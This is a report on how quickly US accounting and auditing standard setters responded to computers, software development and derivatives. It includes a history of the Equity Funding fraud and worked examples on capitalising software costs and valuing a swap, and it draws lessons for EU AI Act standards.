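# How quickly standard setters adapt to new technology: the record in accounting and auditing, and what it suggests for AI standards

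## Who writes the standards and how delay is measured

Accounting standards are detailed rules on how a company measures its income, assets and debts and reports them to outsiders. Auditing standards are rules on how an independent accountant checks those reports. Standard setters are the bodies that write these rules, usually with legal backing. Organised standard setting in the United States dates from 1939, so its boards have had to deal with the arrival of computers, derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) and software that can examine a client's whole ledger. How long they took is relevant to the technical standards that European committees are writing to support the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

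Listed companies report their costs under a few broad headings, such as the cost of goods sold. In 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, voted 7-0 to make them list some of the costs within those headings separately in the notes to their accounts, including purchases of inventory, pay, depreciation and the amortisation of intangible assets. CFO Dive reported that the change applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2026.

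Auditing standards bind auditors rather than the companies they audit. When an audit ends, for example, the audit firm has to assemble a complete file of its work by a set date. In 2024 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), brought that date forward, which did not affect the companies' own figures. The PCAOB reasoned in a Federal Register notice (2024) that auditors could now assemble a file faster than they could on paper, and that a shorter gap leaves less opportunity to alter the file improperly.

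### The bodies and their powers

| Body | Dates | What it writes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) | Accounting: 1939 to 1973. Auditing: since 1939 | US accounting standards until 1973; US auditing standards, since 2003 mainly for private companies | Authority of the profession, with the regulator's tolerance |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 1934 | Its own rules for listed companies; mostly leaves standards to others | Legal authority over listed companies' accounts; oversees the FASB and PCAOB |
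| FASB | 1973 | US accounting standards | Listed companies must follow them because the SEC recognises them |
| PCAOB | Created 2002 | Standards for audits of listed companies and broker-dealers | Binding on registered audit firms once the SEC approves |
| International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) | 2001 | International accounting standards | Binding only where a country or the EU adopts them |
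| International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) | 2002, under this name | International auditing standards | Binding only where a country adopts them |

The SEC has legal power over US company accounts but has mostly chosen not to write the rules itself. According to *Some Reflections on Standards Setting*, a 1989 paper by Ball, a FASB official, the SEC's first chief accountant generally looked to the profession to write them. The AICPA (under a different name until 1957) set accounting standards through part-time committees for 34 years, and people complained about the pace. Its Accounting Principles Board started in 1959 with the idea that research would find the true answers, but it issued no pronouncements for nearly four years. The first two dealt with questions raised by a new tax law, and no research preceded either. Critics blamed the members' other jobs, among other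 things. The FASB, with seven full-time members, took over in 1973.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allows the SEC to recognise a private standard setter only if that body has procedures for "prompt consideration" of emerging issues and changing business practices. When it renewed the FASB's recognition, the SEC (2003) added that it expected the FASB to take up issues the SEC's staff referred to it, and to say so promptly if it could not resolve one in an acceptable time. The SEC kept the right to set accounting rules itself, and remarked that it had rarely declined to accept a FASB standard.

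The AICPA kept setting auditing standards until Congress created the PCAOB. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its standards and budget, according to Cole's *PCAOB (Public Company Accounting Oversight Board)*. The new board began in 2003 by adopting the AICPA's existing standards as a stopgap. In the SEC's *Opening Statement on Auditing Standards and Rules*, its chair Gary Gensler complained that 42 of the 49 "interim standards" were still in use when he came to the agency almost two decades later.

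### From agenda request to effective date

Due process is the fixed series of steps, including drafting, public comment and voting, that a standard must go through. At the FASB, it usually starts with a request. Ball wrote that the board rarely took on a project unprompted, and that most of the urging came from public accountants. A request may not lead to a new standard. CFO Dive reported that an accounting professor in New York asked for new rules on personal financial statements, and that the FASB sought views on the idea but, less than two years after the request, voted not to pursue it.

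If the idea survives, it goes on either the research agenda or the technical agenda, and the difference matters when measuring delay. After a public consultation on its priorities, the FASB (2022) explained that the chair alone can start a research project. Only a majority of the board can put a project on the technical agenda, and only technical projects can end in a standard. Until 2013 the chair alone decided the agenda, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *New agenda process seeks transparency for FASB, GASB* (2013). Board members ask whether the need is widespread, whether a workable solution exists that is worth its cost, and whether they can define the issue's scope. Of the 522 responses to the consultation, 445 dealt only with digital assets such as bitcoin. The chair opened a research project on them in December 2021, and the board opened a technical project in May 2022.

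Staff then research the options, sometimes publishing a discussion paper, and the board votes on an exposure draft, a proposed standard released for public comment. The FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011) set the comment period by the size of the change, generally 60 days or longer for a comprehensive amendment, 25 or longer for a narrower one, and under 15 in an emergency, after consulting the trustees of the foundation that oversees the board. The comment letters go into a public file, so researchers can use them as evidence of lobbying. The board may also hold public hearings. If the comments persuade it to make a significant change, it issues a second exposure draft. The board then holds a final written ballot, which requires a simple majority. The published standard names the dissenters, gives their reasons, and sets an effective date and the terms for companies' transition from the old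 rules.

A project could complete all of these compulsory periods in well under a year, so when drafting takes five or ten years, most of that time goes to research, debate and waiting for the standard setter's attention.

The FASB noticed the problem early. Ball reports that an investment banker told its staff that many proposed deals had a "shelf life" of about three months, so they would have changed before the board could act. In 1984 the FASB set up the Emerging Issues Task Force, a group of senior audit partners and company finance executives, to agree on answers to new accounting questions before companies adopted different practices. In five years the group took up 200 issues and reached agreement on 131. By 2011 its agreements, like the board's own standards, had to be issued as exposure drafts and be approved by a majority of the board.

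The PCAOB follows a similar path, but the SEC must also approve its standards. The PCAOB's *The Standard-Setting Process* describes how staff scan for emerging audit issues, a research team considers whether the standards need changing, and a project may then move to the standard-setting agenda. The board seeks public comment before adopting a standard. Under the U.S. Code's *Sec. 7217*, the SEC then reviews the standard through the procedure it uses for the rules of registered securities associations, which includes another round of public notice and comment. The public had no formal say in the PCAOB's agendas until 2026, when the board held its first comment period on them and then revised them, as Hagy (2026) reported in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*.

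### The European route

European technical standards work differently. Legislators first write broad requirements for a product, and engineers and other experts then write voluntary standards that describe how to meet them. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), a harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised body has adopted at the European Commission's request, for use in applying EU product law. The three recognised bodies are CEN, CENELEC (for electrical matters) and ETSI (for telecommunications).

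The Commission starts by preparing a request, which itself takes time. It consults interested parties and its own departments, has the text translated, and submits it to a committee of member states. In a webinar record, CEN-CENELEC (2021) described these as steps "which cannot be avoided". The request sets a deadline and specifies what the standard must cover. The standards body has a month to accept or decline.

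A technical committee then drafts the standard. For the AI Act this is JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC formed in 2021. Its members are experts who join through national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend but do not draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal* advises committees to allow at least 50 weeks from the approval of a work item to the public enquiry, and leaves 18 weeks for dealing with the comments and writing the final draft. Together these take nearly sixteen months, not counting the enquiry itself, the vote or the Commission's review. Committees spend much of the first 50 weeks making the text testable. They may not use phrases like "sufficiently strong", since two inspectors could disagree about them, and they must attach an annex matching each clause to the legal requirement it covers. A consultant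 also assesses the draft against the law, and the committee must address the consultant's comments before the enquiry opens.

National standards bodies gather comments during the enquiry. The committee revises the text and sends it to the national members for a formal vote. If they approve it, CEN or CENELEC publishes the standard. The Commission then checks whether the standard satisfies the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

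A finished standard may be good engineering advice, but it gains its legal effect, the presumption of conformity, only when its reference is published in the Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the matching legal requirements. According to the European Commission's guidance on AI standards, the burden of proof moves to public authorities, who would have to show that the product does not conform. A company can still ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way.

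### Three lags and a choice of starting date

The time between a new technology and a working rule divides into three parts.

- **Attention lag** runs from the technology's wide commercial use to the day a standard setter opens a formal project on it.
- **Drafting lag** runs from the opening of the project to the issue of the final standard.
- **Application lag** runs from the final standard to the date its use becomes mandatory or has legal effect.

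At the FASB, a formal project opens when the board adds it to the technical agenda, and at the PCAOB when it joins the standard-setting agenda. Research before that point counts as attention lag. In Europe, the project opens when the Commission issues its request. A PCAOB standard counts as final when the board adopts it, so the wait for SEC approval is part of application lag. Application lag also includes the wait between a European standard's publication and its reference in the Official Journal.

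The choice of starting date can greatly change the measured delay. In an invented example, a firm starts selling a warehouse sensor in 2000 that counts stock automatically, and auditors want to know whether they can rely on its count instead of watching people count boxes. By 2005 most large retailers use the sensor. An audit firm writes to the standard setter in 2008, and research starts in 2009. The board opens a formal project in 2011, proposes a standard in 2013 and issues it in 2015. Auditors must follow it from 2017.

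| Starting date | Years to final standard (2015) | Years to mandatory use (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| First sale, 2000 | 15 | 17 |
| Wide commercial use, 2005 | 10 | 12 |
| Request to the board, 2008 | 7 | 9 |
| Research project, 2009 | 6 | 8 |
| Formal project, 2011 | 4 | 6 |
| Proposed standard, 2013 | 2 | 4 |

Someone could truthfully put the delay at two years or at seventeen, depending on the dates chosen. This report measures delay from wide commercial use, so the sensor has an attention lag of six years, a drafting lag of four and an application lag of two. Starting from the first sale would blame the board for years when hardly anyone had the device. Starting from the formal project would let the board choose its own starting date, and a board that ignored a technology for twenty years and then wrote a standard in one would look very quick. Nobody announces the day a technology comes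 into wide use, so the best available date is usually a year or a range of years, which makes the attention lag uncertain too.

The PCAOB's *Releases and Rule Filings* show that its standard on audit firms' internal quality control, QC 1000, began in public as a consultation paper in December 2019. The PCAOB formally proposed the standard in November 2022 and adopted it in May 2024. The process took almost four and a half years counting from the consultation paper, or eighteen months counting from the proposal.

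The age of a standard is also a poor guide to delay. The SEC (2019) noted that the US standard on auditing accounting estimates dated from April 1988. The PCAOB adopted its replacement in December 2018, partly to push auditors to look harder for management bias. Counting all thirty years as delay can overstate it, because the standard may have been adequate for much of that time. Average drafting times can understate delay, because they exclude requests that a board turns down.

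### Adapting well

A standard issued quickly can still be a bad one, so the criteria for adapting well also include three things that are harder to measure than a date.

One test is whether the standard needs few early corrections, meaning amendments, postponements or withdrawals in its first few years. QC 1000 does poorly on this. The PCAOB extended its effective date in August 2025, and in June 2026 it proposed to rescind some of the requirements, including one that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The PCAOB calls the changes narrow and targeted. But early corrections can also reflect politics, as the headline's reference to the Biden era suggests. The SEC appoints the board, and a new majority may undo a standard it dislikes whether or not the drafting was at fault.

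The FASB's rules also require a standard's expected benefits to exceed its perceived costs, though the FASB acknowledges that reliable figures are seldom possible. Much of the evidence on cost therefore comes from the companies and audit firms that pay it, which have a reason to overstate it.

The last is that the failure the standard was meant to prevent does not happen again. This takes the longest to observe, because a decade without a repeat may be due more to a calm market than to the rule. A standard only a few years old can be judged on little besides its corrections and its cost.

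## Case history: computers in accounting and auditing

Businesses installed their first computers in the 1950s, but most auditors had little reason to pay attention to them until the 1960s. *Auditing & EDP* (Davis, 1968) dates the first commercially available computer to 1951 and the first business installation to 1954. (EDP, or electronic data processing, was the usual term for business computing.) The models that ordinary companies bought in large numbers dated from the early 1960s, and more than half of the computers in place in mid-1967 had been there for less than three years. Wide commercial use therefore began between 1960 and 1965.

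### The 1968 guide

A company with paper ledgers protects itself partly by dividing the work. One clerk opens the post, another records the cheques, and a third takes them to the bank, so each has a chance to notice the others' mistakes or theft. But a computer can do most of the recording in one program run by a few people. Davis described a programmer who sometimes also operated the computer at a firm that processed a bank's data. While operating it, he inserted a patch that made the overdraft report skip his own account, and then he overdrew the account. The fraud was discovered only because the computer broke down and someone had to prepare the report by hand.

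Records also moved onto punched cards, tape and disk, which an auditor could not read without a computer. Auditors talked of working "around" the computer, by checking printouts against source documents, or "through" it, by testing the programs. Davis avoided both terms, since "around" suggested that an auditor could ignore the computer. He advised auditors to examine the controls in every case and then use whichever tests were cheaper and more effective. For a small, simple system, that usually meant checking printouts.

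IBM's earlier *In Line Electronic Accounting Internal Control and Audit Trail* dealt with the 305 RAMAC, one of the company's early disk machines. It left each user to develop suitable controls with its auditors, because experience with such systems was still limited. The 1968 guide went much further. In March 1966 the president of the AICPA had appointed an eight-member task force with Davis as chairman, and almost 100 people in practice and industry reviewed the text.

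Auditors were not required to follow the book. Its preface described it as a starting point for agreement among experts and stated that it set no standard, because the AICPA's governing council had not acted on it. The profession had detailed guidance on computers at most eight years after they came into wide use, but it had no standard on them for more than six years after that.

One reason for the wait appears in the guide, where Davis argued that auditing standards should not depend on who or what keeps the books. A requirement to gather enough evidence applies equally to a ledger and a computer tape, and only the procedures for gathering it need to change. If he was right, a profession could go a long time without a computer standard and without great harm. The weakness in his argument is that somebody still has to make sure auditors learn the new procedures.

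### What SAS 3 required

In December 1974, the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 3 (SAS 3), *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control*. Auditors already had to study a client's internal accounting controls, the checks that protect its assets and keep its records reliable, before deciding how much testing to do. SAS 3 set out how to do this when a computer did some of the client's accounting.

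It divided the controls into two groups. General controls cover the whole computer operation, including who may change a program, who may enter the machine room, and whether the people who write programs also run them. Application controls cover the input, processing and output of one task, such as payroll. A payroll program that rejects a timesheet showing 200 hours in a week contains an application control. A rule that no programmer may alter the live program without approval is a general control. The division matters because the limit on hours offers little protection if a programmer can quietly remove it.

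The auditor's work went in steps:

1. Make a preliminary review of how transactions flow through the system, how far the client uses the computer for significant accounting work, and what controls exist.
2. Decide whether the computer controls look strong enough to rely on.
3. If so, complete the review and test whether the controls really operated during the year.
4. Set the amount of direct checking of balances and transactions according to the result.

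A programmed control often leaves no signature or stamp for an auditor to check. The AICPA's *Management, control, and audit of advanced EDP systems* (1977) gave the example of a credit limit. The auditor can run a separate program on a year's sales file to look for sales that broke the company's credit policy. If it finds none, the limit has probably worked.

After SAS 3, auditors could no longer work without knowing anything about the computer. They had to understand the whole system, simple or complex, well enough to identify its essential controls. They did not have to audit by computer, and an auditor who decided at the second step not to rely on the computer controls could get the evidence from other tests.

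### The Equity Funding fraud

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold life insurance and mutual fund shares as a package. A customer might buy $1,000 of shares, pledge them for a $400 loan, and spend the loan on the first year's insurance premium. The company recorded the loans as assets and its commissions as income. In March 1973, after a former employee tipped off a regulator and a financial analyst, the press began to question the company's accounts. Equity Funding filed for bankruptcy in early April.

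The AICPA's board set up a special committee that May to consider whether the case called for changes in auditing standards. According to the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), the main falsification was simple. Staff wrote fictitious journal entries by hand, each increasing the total for customers' loans and commission income to match. They made almost no attempt to produce supporting papers, and the individual loan accounts never added up to the false total. By the end of 1972, about $61 million of the loans, 61% of the total, did not exist, and the figure was $62.3 million at the date of bankruptcy.

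When the auditors asked for a list of the loans behind the 1972 total, staff programmed the computer to print the genuine loans repeatedly until they added up to that total. To hide the repeats, they had it leave off the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. If the auditors picked the same loan twice, staff produced papers for another loan with the same balance and last three digits, or forged some.

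A separate scheme, begun in 1969, used invented life insurance policies. Equity Funding's insurance subsidiary passed the risk on many of its policies to other insurers, a normal practice called reinsurance, and received net cash of about 80% of the first year's premium. Invented policies brought in the same cash, but in later years the subsidiary owed the other insurers renewal premiums on customers who did not exist, so it had to invent ever more policies every year to raise the money. By the end of 1972, about $2.1 billion of the subsidiary's $3.2 billion of life insurance in force was fictitious. In this scheme the computer saved a great deal of labour, because staff used it to rebuild the subsidiary's journals and ledger for all of 1972. They spread the invented policies through the year, since recording them all in one month might have looked odd.

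| Fictitious or inflated assets | $ million |
|---|---|
| Customers' loans | 62.3 |
| Other receivables and investments | 37.7 |
| Investment in the insurance subsidiary, written off | 35.4 |
| Non-existent commercial paper (short-term company debt) | 8.0 |
| Total | 143.4 |

Flory and Cooper (1976), in *Equity Funding*, described the $62 million as bogus insurance policies, but the committee's breakdown lists it as loans. The bogus policies promised death benefits totaling billions of dollars.

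Some of the boldest deceptions needed hardly any technology. Staff rented an office in Chicago under a name very close to that of a real bank, so that the auditors' letter asking for confirmation of $24 million of bonds would go to the conspirators. When no letter came for several days, they feared that the post office had delivered it to the real bank, but the auditors had forgotten to post it.

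The AICPA committee that reviewed the Equity Funding fraud objected to the newspapers' phrase "computer fraud" and preferred "computer-assisted fraud", because the machine helped to hide false entries that people had already made. It concluded that customary procedures, properly applied by hand, would have given a reasonable chance of catching the fraud, and it recommended no new standards for computerised records. It found auditing standards generally adequate, with two exceptions. Auditors of life insurers might sometimes need to confirm policies directly with policyholders, and another AICPA committee was already studying the problems posed by transactions between related parties, which in this case were dealings with foreign companies that Equity Funding secretly controlled.

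The profession was judging its own rules and had an obvious interest in finding them sound. A jury had convicted three of the accountants involved, in May 1975, and civil suits were still running. The committee also considered only what auditors would customarily do, not what these auditors had done. Its account of the mechanics is more solid, because it drew on the work of the bankruptcy trustee and the new auditors whom the court had appointed. One part of its argument deserves some doubt. The first procedure it listed for catching the false loans was to prepare a list under the auditor's own control, with full names and numbers. With tens of millions of dollars in small loans on a computer, this would take either a great deal of clerical work or an auditor who could run a program. The committee noted that an auditor who relied on the client's programs would need enough training to test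 them. Auditors would have had to work differently to do this, even under the same standards.

### Did the scandal produce the standard?

Much of the groundwork for SAS 3 came before the Equity Funding fraud became public in March 1973, although histories of computer auditing often treat the fraud as the event that forced the profession to act. The timing seems to fit that account, since SAS 3 followed 21 months after the fraud became public.

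The people behind the 1966 task force and the 1968 guide already thought the subject needed settling. The contents list of the AICPA's *Committee handbook, 1971-72* (1971) includes a committee on "Auditing EDP Systems", so the AICPA had a committee on the subject more than a year before the scandal. SAS 3 also extended a rule on internal control that was itself new. The rule came from Statement on Auditing Procedure No. 54, which *Statements on Auditing Procedure*, a list of the AICPA's older pronouncements, dates to November 1972. Once the AICPA had rewritten its general rule on controls, explaining how it applied to computers was a natural next step.

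The official inquiry into the Equity Funding scandal cannot have been the source of SAS 3. AICPA's *Committee handbook, 1974-1976* (1974) lists "Computer Auditing" and "Review of Equity Funding" as separate bodies. The Equity Funding committee published its report in June 1975, six months after SAS 3, and saw no need for a computer standard.

This evidence does not prove that a draft of SAS 3 existed before March 1973, since a committee can exist for years without producing much. Newspaper stories about a computer fraud may well have given the project higher priority or made committee members less inclined to argue over details. In May 1973 the AICPA's board resolved that any needed changes should not wait for the lawsuits to end. Under the definitions used here, a change that a public failure speeds up counts as scandal-driven, so the classification depends on whether the scandal sped up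 SAS 3, which remains unsettled. The most defensible reading is that SAS 3 began as an anticipatory change and that the scandal may have hurried it.

The scandal's influence is easier to see in standards that were not about computers. The AICPA issued one on related-party transactions in July 1975, within weeks of the committee's report, and two more in January 1977, on detecting errors and irregularities and on illegal acts by clients. In a memorandum printed in the U.S. Senate's *Accounting and Auditing Practices and Procedures* (1977), the AICPA named Equity Funding among the frauds that had rightly led people to demand higher standards, and admitted that auditors had lacked clear guidance on related parties. The AICPA was then defending itself against a Senate staff report that called for more federal control, so it had reason to stress how well it had responded. Even so, the subjects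 of the new standards match the weaknesses the fraud had exposed.

### What auditors actually did

Few firms changed their methods because of the news. In November 1973, eight months after the fraud came out, Flory and Cooper surveyed 500 US accounting firms and practitioners and received 105 usable replies. Only 3% had formally changed how they audited computerised accounts, and 42% had gone no further than informal suggestions among staff. Another 23% were waiting for the lawsuits to finish, and 7% had not heard of the case. The larger firms were somewhat more active, and three of the 15 national and international firms had set up a study committee. The percentages are rough because only about a fifth of those surveyed replied. The survey also came a year before SAS 3, so it measures the effect of the scandal alone.

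To help auditors meet the requirements of SAS 3, the AICPA wrote a guide describing typical controls and tests, *Auditor's study and evaluation of internal control in EDP systems*. It published the guide as a draft in March 1976 and in final form in 1977, so auditors waited more than two years after SAS 3 for a full official explanation of how to apply it. A further draft guide, the AICPA's *Computer assisted audit techniques* (1978), covered the software and techniques that auditors themselves could use.

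The best evidence of practice in these years comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, whose members work inside companies and check them on management's behalf. Some of its committee members suspected that internal auditors were handling computers badly and wanted an objective study. *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (1977), an issue of the trade newsletter *EDP Analyzer*, describes the study that followed. IBM gave $500,000, and the Stanford Research Institute began the fieldwork in 1975. It sent questionnaires to the top manager, the head of data processing and the chief auditor at each of 500 US organisations, and 283 organisations responded. It also telephoned 100 of those that had not replied, to see whether they differed, and visited 45 organisations in North America, Europe and Japan.

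The researchers collected more than 200 control techniques and 28 audit techniques already in use somewhere, but most auditors did not have them. Participants in the project told the newsletter that most audit tools were inadequate even for batch systems, the simplest kind, which process transactions in groups. Nearly every organisation they contacted still treated computer auditing as a specialty, although most kept their financial records on computers. The newsletter's editors added that internal auditors too often audited "around" the machine, checking some outputs but not the controls in the programs.

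SAS 3 bound outside auditors, so the study does not directly test whether they obeyed it. It is still a useful indication of auditing practice at the time. It probably overstates how advanced that practice was, because the main survey covered only organisations that spent at least $22,000 a month on renting computer equipment, and smaller users are unlikely to have been ahead of them. Nine years after Davis's guide, the methods it described had not reached most of the people who needed them.

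Fraud may also have drawn attention away from the larger problem of errors in badly checked programs. The same newsletter summarised studies by the US General Accounting Office, the federal government's auditor, which had found 69 computer crimes in federal programmes, with total losses of just over $2.1 million. Auditors estimated that errors in a single US Navy program, which scheduled overhauls of aircraft equipment, had cost millions of dollars, although Navy officials disputed the amount.

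### From a computer standard to ordinary standards

SAS 3 lasted just under ten years. In July 1984 the AICPA replaced it with SAS 48, *The Effects of Computer Processing on the Audit of Financial Statements*, which moved the guidance on computers from a separate standard into the general standards on planning, analytical review, internal control and evidence. An auditor planning any audit now had to consider how the client processed its accounts and whether the team needed specialist skills. SAS 48 applied to audits of periods beginning after 31 August 1984, less than two months after it came out.

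The change partly tidied the standards, but it also corrected SAS 3's assumption that a computer was a special feature of some clients, run by its own department in its own room. A separate standard made sense in those conditions, but by 1984 desktop machines were spreading through ordinary offices. A business with one computer and one bookkeeper did not have the separation of programmers from operators that auditors looked for under SAS 3. The AICPA was still unsure where this would lead. Its *Response to the Issue Widespread Computerization and Automation of Business Operations* (1985) quoted a forecast that information technology would revolutionise business practice within two decades.

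Standard setters took much longer to deal with the loss of paper evidence. In its 1977 guideline on advanced systems, an AICPA task force warned that traditional documents were disappearing. Without a paper invoice, an auditor has to rely on the electronic one, which is only as trustworthy as the controls that stop someone altering it. The task force offered possible approaches but no final solutions, and called for research. The standards addressed the problem in December 1996 with SAS 80, which stated that where important information existed only in electronic form, checking balances directly might not be enough and auditors might also have to test controls.

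SAS 94 extended that point in 2001. It amended the AICPA's internal control standard because businesses of all sizes were using information technology in ways that affected their controls. Auditors had to learn how a client's systems started, recorded and processed transactions, and how journal entries got into the ledger, including unusual ones that people made outside the normal routine. SAS 80 came 19 years after the task force's warning, and SAS 94 came 24 years after it.

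That last item had been central to the Equity Funding fraud. WorldCom, a telephone company, collapsed in 2002 after staff used manual journal entries to turn billions of dollars of operating costs into assets. Later that year a new fraud standard, SAS 99, specifically required auditors to test journal entries. Judged by whether the failure recurred, the 1970s response did poorly, although the people who wrote it had thought existing procedures would be enough if auditors applied them properly. Existing procedures, properly applied, might also have been enough at WorldCom.

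### Accounting for the cost of software

Computers raised a separate question for accounting standard setters, which was how companies should account for the cost of writing a program. A company can treat the cost as an expense, which reduces this year's profit by the full amount, or capitalise it, which means recording it as an asset and spreading the cost over the years the program is in use. Capitalising makes current profit look better, and it leaves a worthless asset in the accounts if the software then fails.

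Software became a separate product after IBM announced in 1969 that it would price much of its software separately from its machines. Companies that sold software accounted for its cost in different ways, and in August 1983 the SEC barred listed companies from starting to capitalise it until the FASB settled the matter. Two years later the FASB issued Statement No. 86 (FAS 86), which required companies to expense the costs of software for sale until they had established technological feasibility by finishing a detailed program design or, if there was none, a working model. After that, they had to capitalise the remaining production costs until the product was ready for release.

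That rule fits a team that designs everything first and codes afterwards. A team that works without a detailed design has a working model only near the end, when few costs remain to capitalise. Microsoft, for example, has said in its annual reports that its products generally reach feasibility shortly before release. The rule therefore gives different results for two companies that spend the same amount on the same product but organise the work differently.

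FAS 86 left out software that companies write for their own use, such as a payroll system. The FASB knew this, but most companies were expensing those costs, and the board was not persuaded that this was wrong or a significant problem. Companies began to account for the costs differently, and the SEC's staff asked for guidance in 1994. In March 1998 an AICPA committee issued Statement of Position 98-1 (SOP 98-1) with the FASB's clearance. It based the accounting for a project's costs on the stage at which they were incurred.

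| Stage | Typical work | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary project | Comparing options, choosing a supplier or approach | Expense |
| Application development | Detailed design, coding, installing, testing | Capitalise |
| Post-implementation and operation | Training, maintenance | Expense |

Companies had to expense some costs, such as training, as they arose. They could start capitalising costs only once the preliminary stage was over, management had committed the money, and completion was probable, and they had to stop when the software was substantially complete and ready for use. The FASB later moved the text into its single codification of US accounting rules, and in 2018 it extended the same approach to the cost of setting up software that a company rents over the internet.

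### A $10 million project, built two ways

Suppose a company spends $10 million on a new ordering system: $1 million on choosing an approach, $7 million on design, coding and testing, and $2 million on training and early maintenance. It does the work in that order, within one year, and expects to use the system for the next five. Under SOP 98-1 it expenses $3 million and capitalises $7 million. Profit falls by $3 million in the year of the project and by $1.4 million in each of the next five. If the company had expensed everything, profit would have fallen by $10 million in the first year and not at all afterwards.

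Suppose instead that the same company builds the same system in 20 two-week cycles, at $500,000 each. This method, usually called agile development, spread widely after a group of programmers published a manifesto for it in 2001. In each cycle the team chooses a few features, builds and releases them, and fixes what users complain about. Coding and testing still take 70% of the money, or $350,000 a cycle. But the team is choosing one feature while it codes another and repairs a third, and the same programmer may do all three in one morning, so nobody can identify the day on which the preliminary stage ended.

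| How the company reads the stages | Capitalised | Expensed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Each cycle is a small project with its own stages | $7.0 million | $3.0 million |
| The design stays open until cycle 16, so development starts at cycle 17 | $1.4 million | $8.6 million |
| The system is in use after cycle 1, and the rest is maintenance | $0.35 million | $9.65 million |

The most generous reading gives an asset twenty times the size of the strictest one for the same work. Treating all the later cycles as maintenance would be hard to defend, because SOP 98-1 let companies capitalise upgrades that added functions. But it also told them to expense maintenance and minor upgrades together when they could not separate the two at a reasonable cost, so a company with poor time records could end up close to the strictest figure anyway. To reach $7 million, a company would need its programmers to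 log their hours by type of work.

The FASB added software costs to its technical agenda in June 2022 and issued Accounting Standards Update 2025-06 in September 2025. The update removes the project stages. Under it, a company starts to capitalise software costs when management has authorised and committed to fund the project and it is probable that the company will complete the software and use it as intended. Completion is not considered probable while there is significant uncertainty about development, either because the software has novel or unproven features whose uncertainty has not yet been resolved through coding and testing, or because the team has not fixed its main performance requirements or keeps substantially revising them.

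In the example, if the team resolved the last serious doubt at the end of cycle 5, it would capitalise the coding and testing in the other 15 cycles, or $5.25 million. Another company might put that point at the end of cycle 10 and capitalise $3.5 million. Companies still have to use judgement, but they now judge whether the software will work, which their managers have to consider anyway. The update becomes mandatory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027. It does not change the 1985 rule for software that companies sell, including its test of technological feasibility.

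SOP 98-1 reasonably described how large companies ran software projects in 1998. It went out of date because it used the order of work as a sign of how certain the outcome was. When projects ran in sequence, a company with a finished plan usually knew what it was building. Once the order changed, it no longer indicated certainty, though the question of certainty still mattered. SAS 3, an auditing standard, had a milder version of this problem because it treated a separate computer department as normal. Davis's broad principles did not need this kind of repair, but broad principles had also left most auditors without the skills to apply them.

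### The measured lags

| Standard | Technology or practice | Wide use | Final standard | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS 3 | Accounts kept on computers | 1960 to 1965 | December 1974 | 10 to 15 |
| FAS 86 | Software sold as a product | About 1970 | August 1985 | About 15 |
| SOP 98-1 | Software written for a company's own use | 1960 to 1965 | March 1998 | 33 to 38 |
| ASU 2025-06 | Software built in short cycles | 2005 to 2010 | September 2025 | 15 to 20 |

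The dates for wide use are estimates. The one for short cycles is the least certain, since companies adopted the method gradually and to different degrees. The SAS 3 project has no firm start date, so its attention lag and drafting lag cannot be separated. Where the two can be separated, attention lag is much longer. The FASB took at most two years to write FAS 86 after the SEC forced the issue. It took just over three years to write the 2025 update, after waiting 12 to 17 years to open that project. Application lag ranged from about four months for FAS 86 to more than two years for the 2025 update.

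SOP 98-1 has the longest gap, and that gap also exaggerates the standard setters' slowness the most. For much of that time companies mostly expensed the cost of software for their own use, and the FASB considered the question in 1985 and decided not to act. If the board was right in 1985, the delay began in 1994, when the SEC's staff asked for a rule, and lasted under four years.

These four standards are also not independent tests, because they come from two overlapping groups of accountants in one country, backed by the SEC and dealing with one family of machines. The history can disprove a simple claim, such as that nobody in the profession worked on computers until Equity Funding collapsed. But we can't tell from it how much time the scandal saved, because that would require knowing when SAS 3 would have appeared if the fraud had stayed hidden for another two years.

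## Case history: derivatives

Unlike computers, which mainly changed how companies kept their books, derivatives gave companies assets and debts that the books did not record. A company could enter into a derivative contract at no cost and gain or lose millions within a month, but its balance sheet would not change because it recorded items at their original cost. In May 1986 the FASB opened a project that covered the problem. It issued its main response, Statement No. 133 (FAS 133), in June 1998, and most companies had to apply it from January 2001.

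The FASB considered defining derivatives by listing familiar kinds, such as futures, options and swaps, but new kinds kept appearing and any list would have gone out of date. *Accounting for Derivative Instruments and Hedging Activities* (1998), the full text of FAS 133, therefore defines them by three features: the payment depends on an outside price or rate, usually multiplied by a stated quantity; entering the contract takes little or no money; and the parties can settle by paying the difference in cash, or in something that converts easily to cash.

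### A swap that costs nothing

Suppose a company has a five-year bank loan of $100 million at a floating rate, currently 5%. To protect itself against rising rates, it signs a five-year interest-rate swap with another bank. Each year it will pay that bank a fixed 5% on $100 million and receive the market rate on the same sum. The $100 million, called the notional amount, is used only to calculate the payments and never changes hands. With the market rate at 5%, the two streams of payments are worth the same, so the swap costs nothing to enter.

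Soon after the signing, rates rise to 6% and stay there. The company now receives $6 million a year and pays $5 million, a gain of $1 million at the end of each of the next five years. Money due later is worth less than money today, so each payment has to be discounted at 6%:

$1 million × (1/1.06 + 1/1.06² + 1/1.06³ + 1/1.06⁴ + 1/1.06⁵) = $4.21 million

The company could sell the swap for about that much. If rates had fallen to 4%, it would have had to pay about $4.5 million to get out. But cost-based accounts record an asset at what the company paid for it, and the company paid nothing for the swap. Before FAS 133, companies usually recorded only the yearly difference as it fell due, so the swap's value did not appear on the balance sheet in either case.

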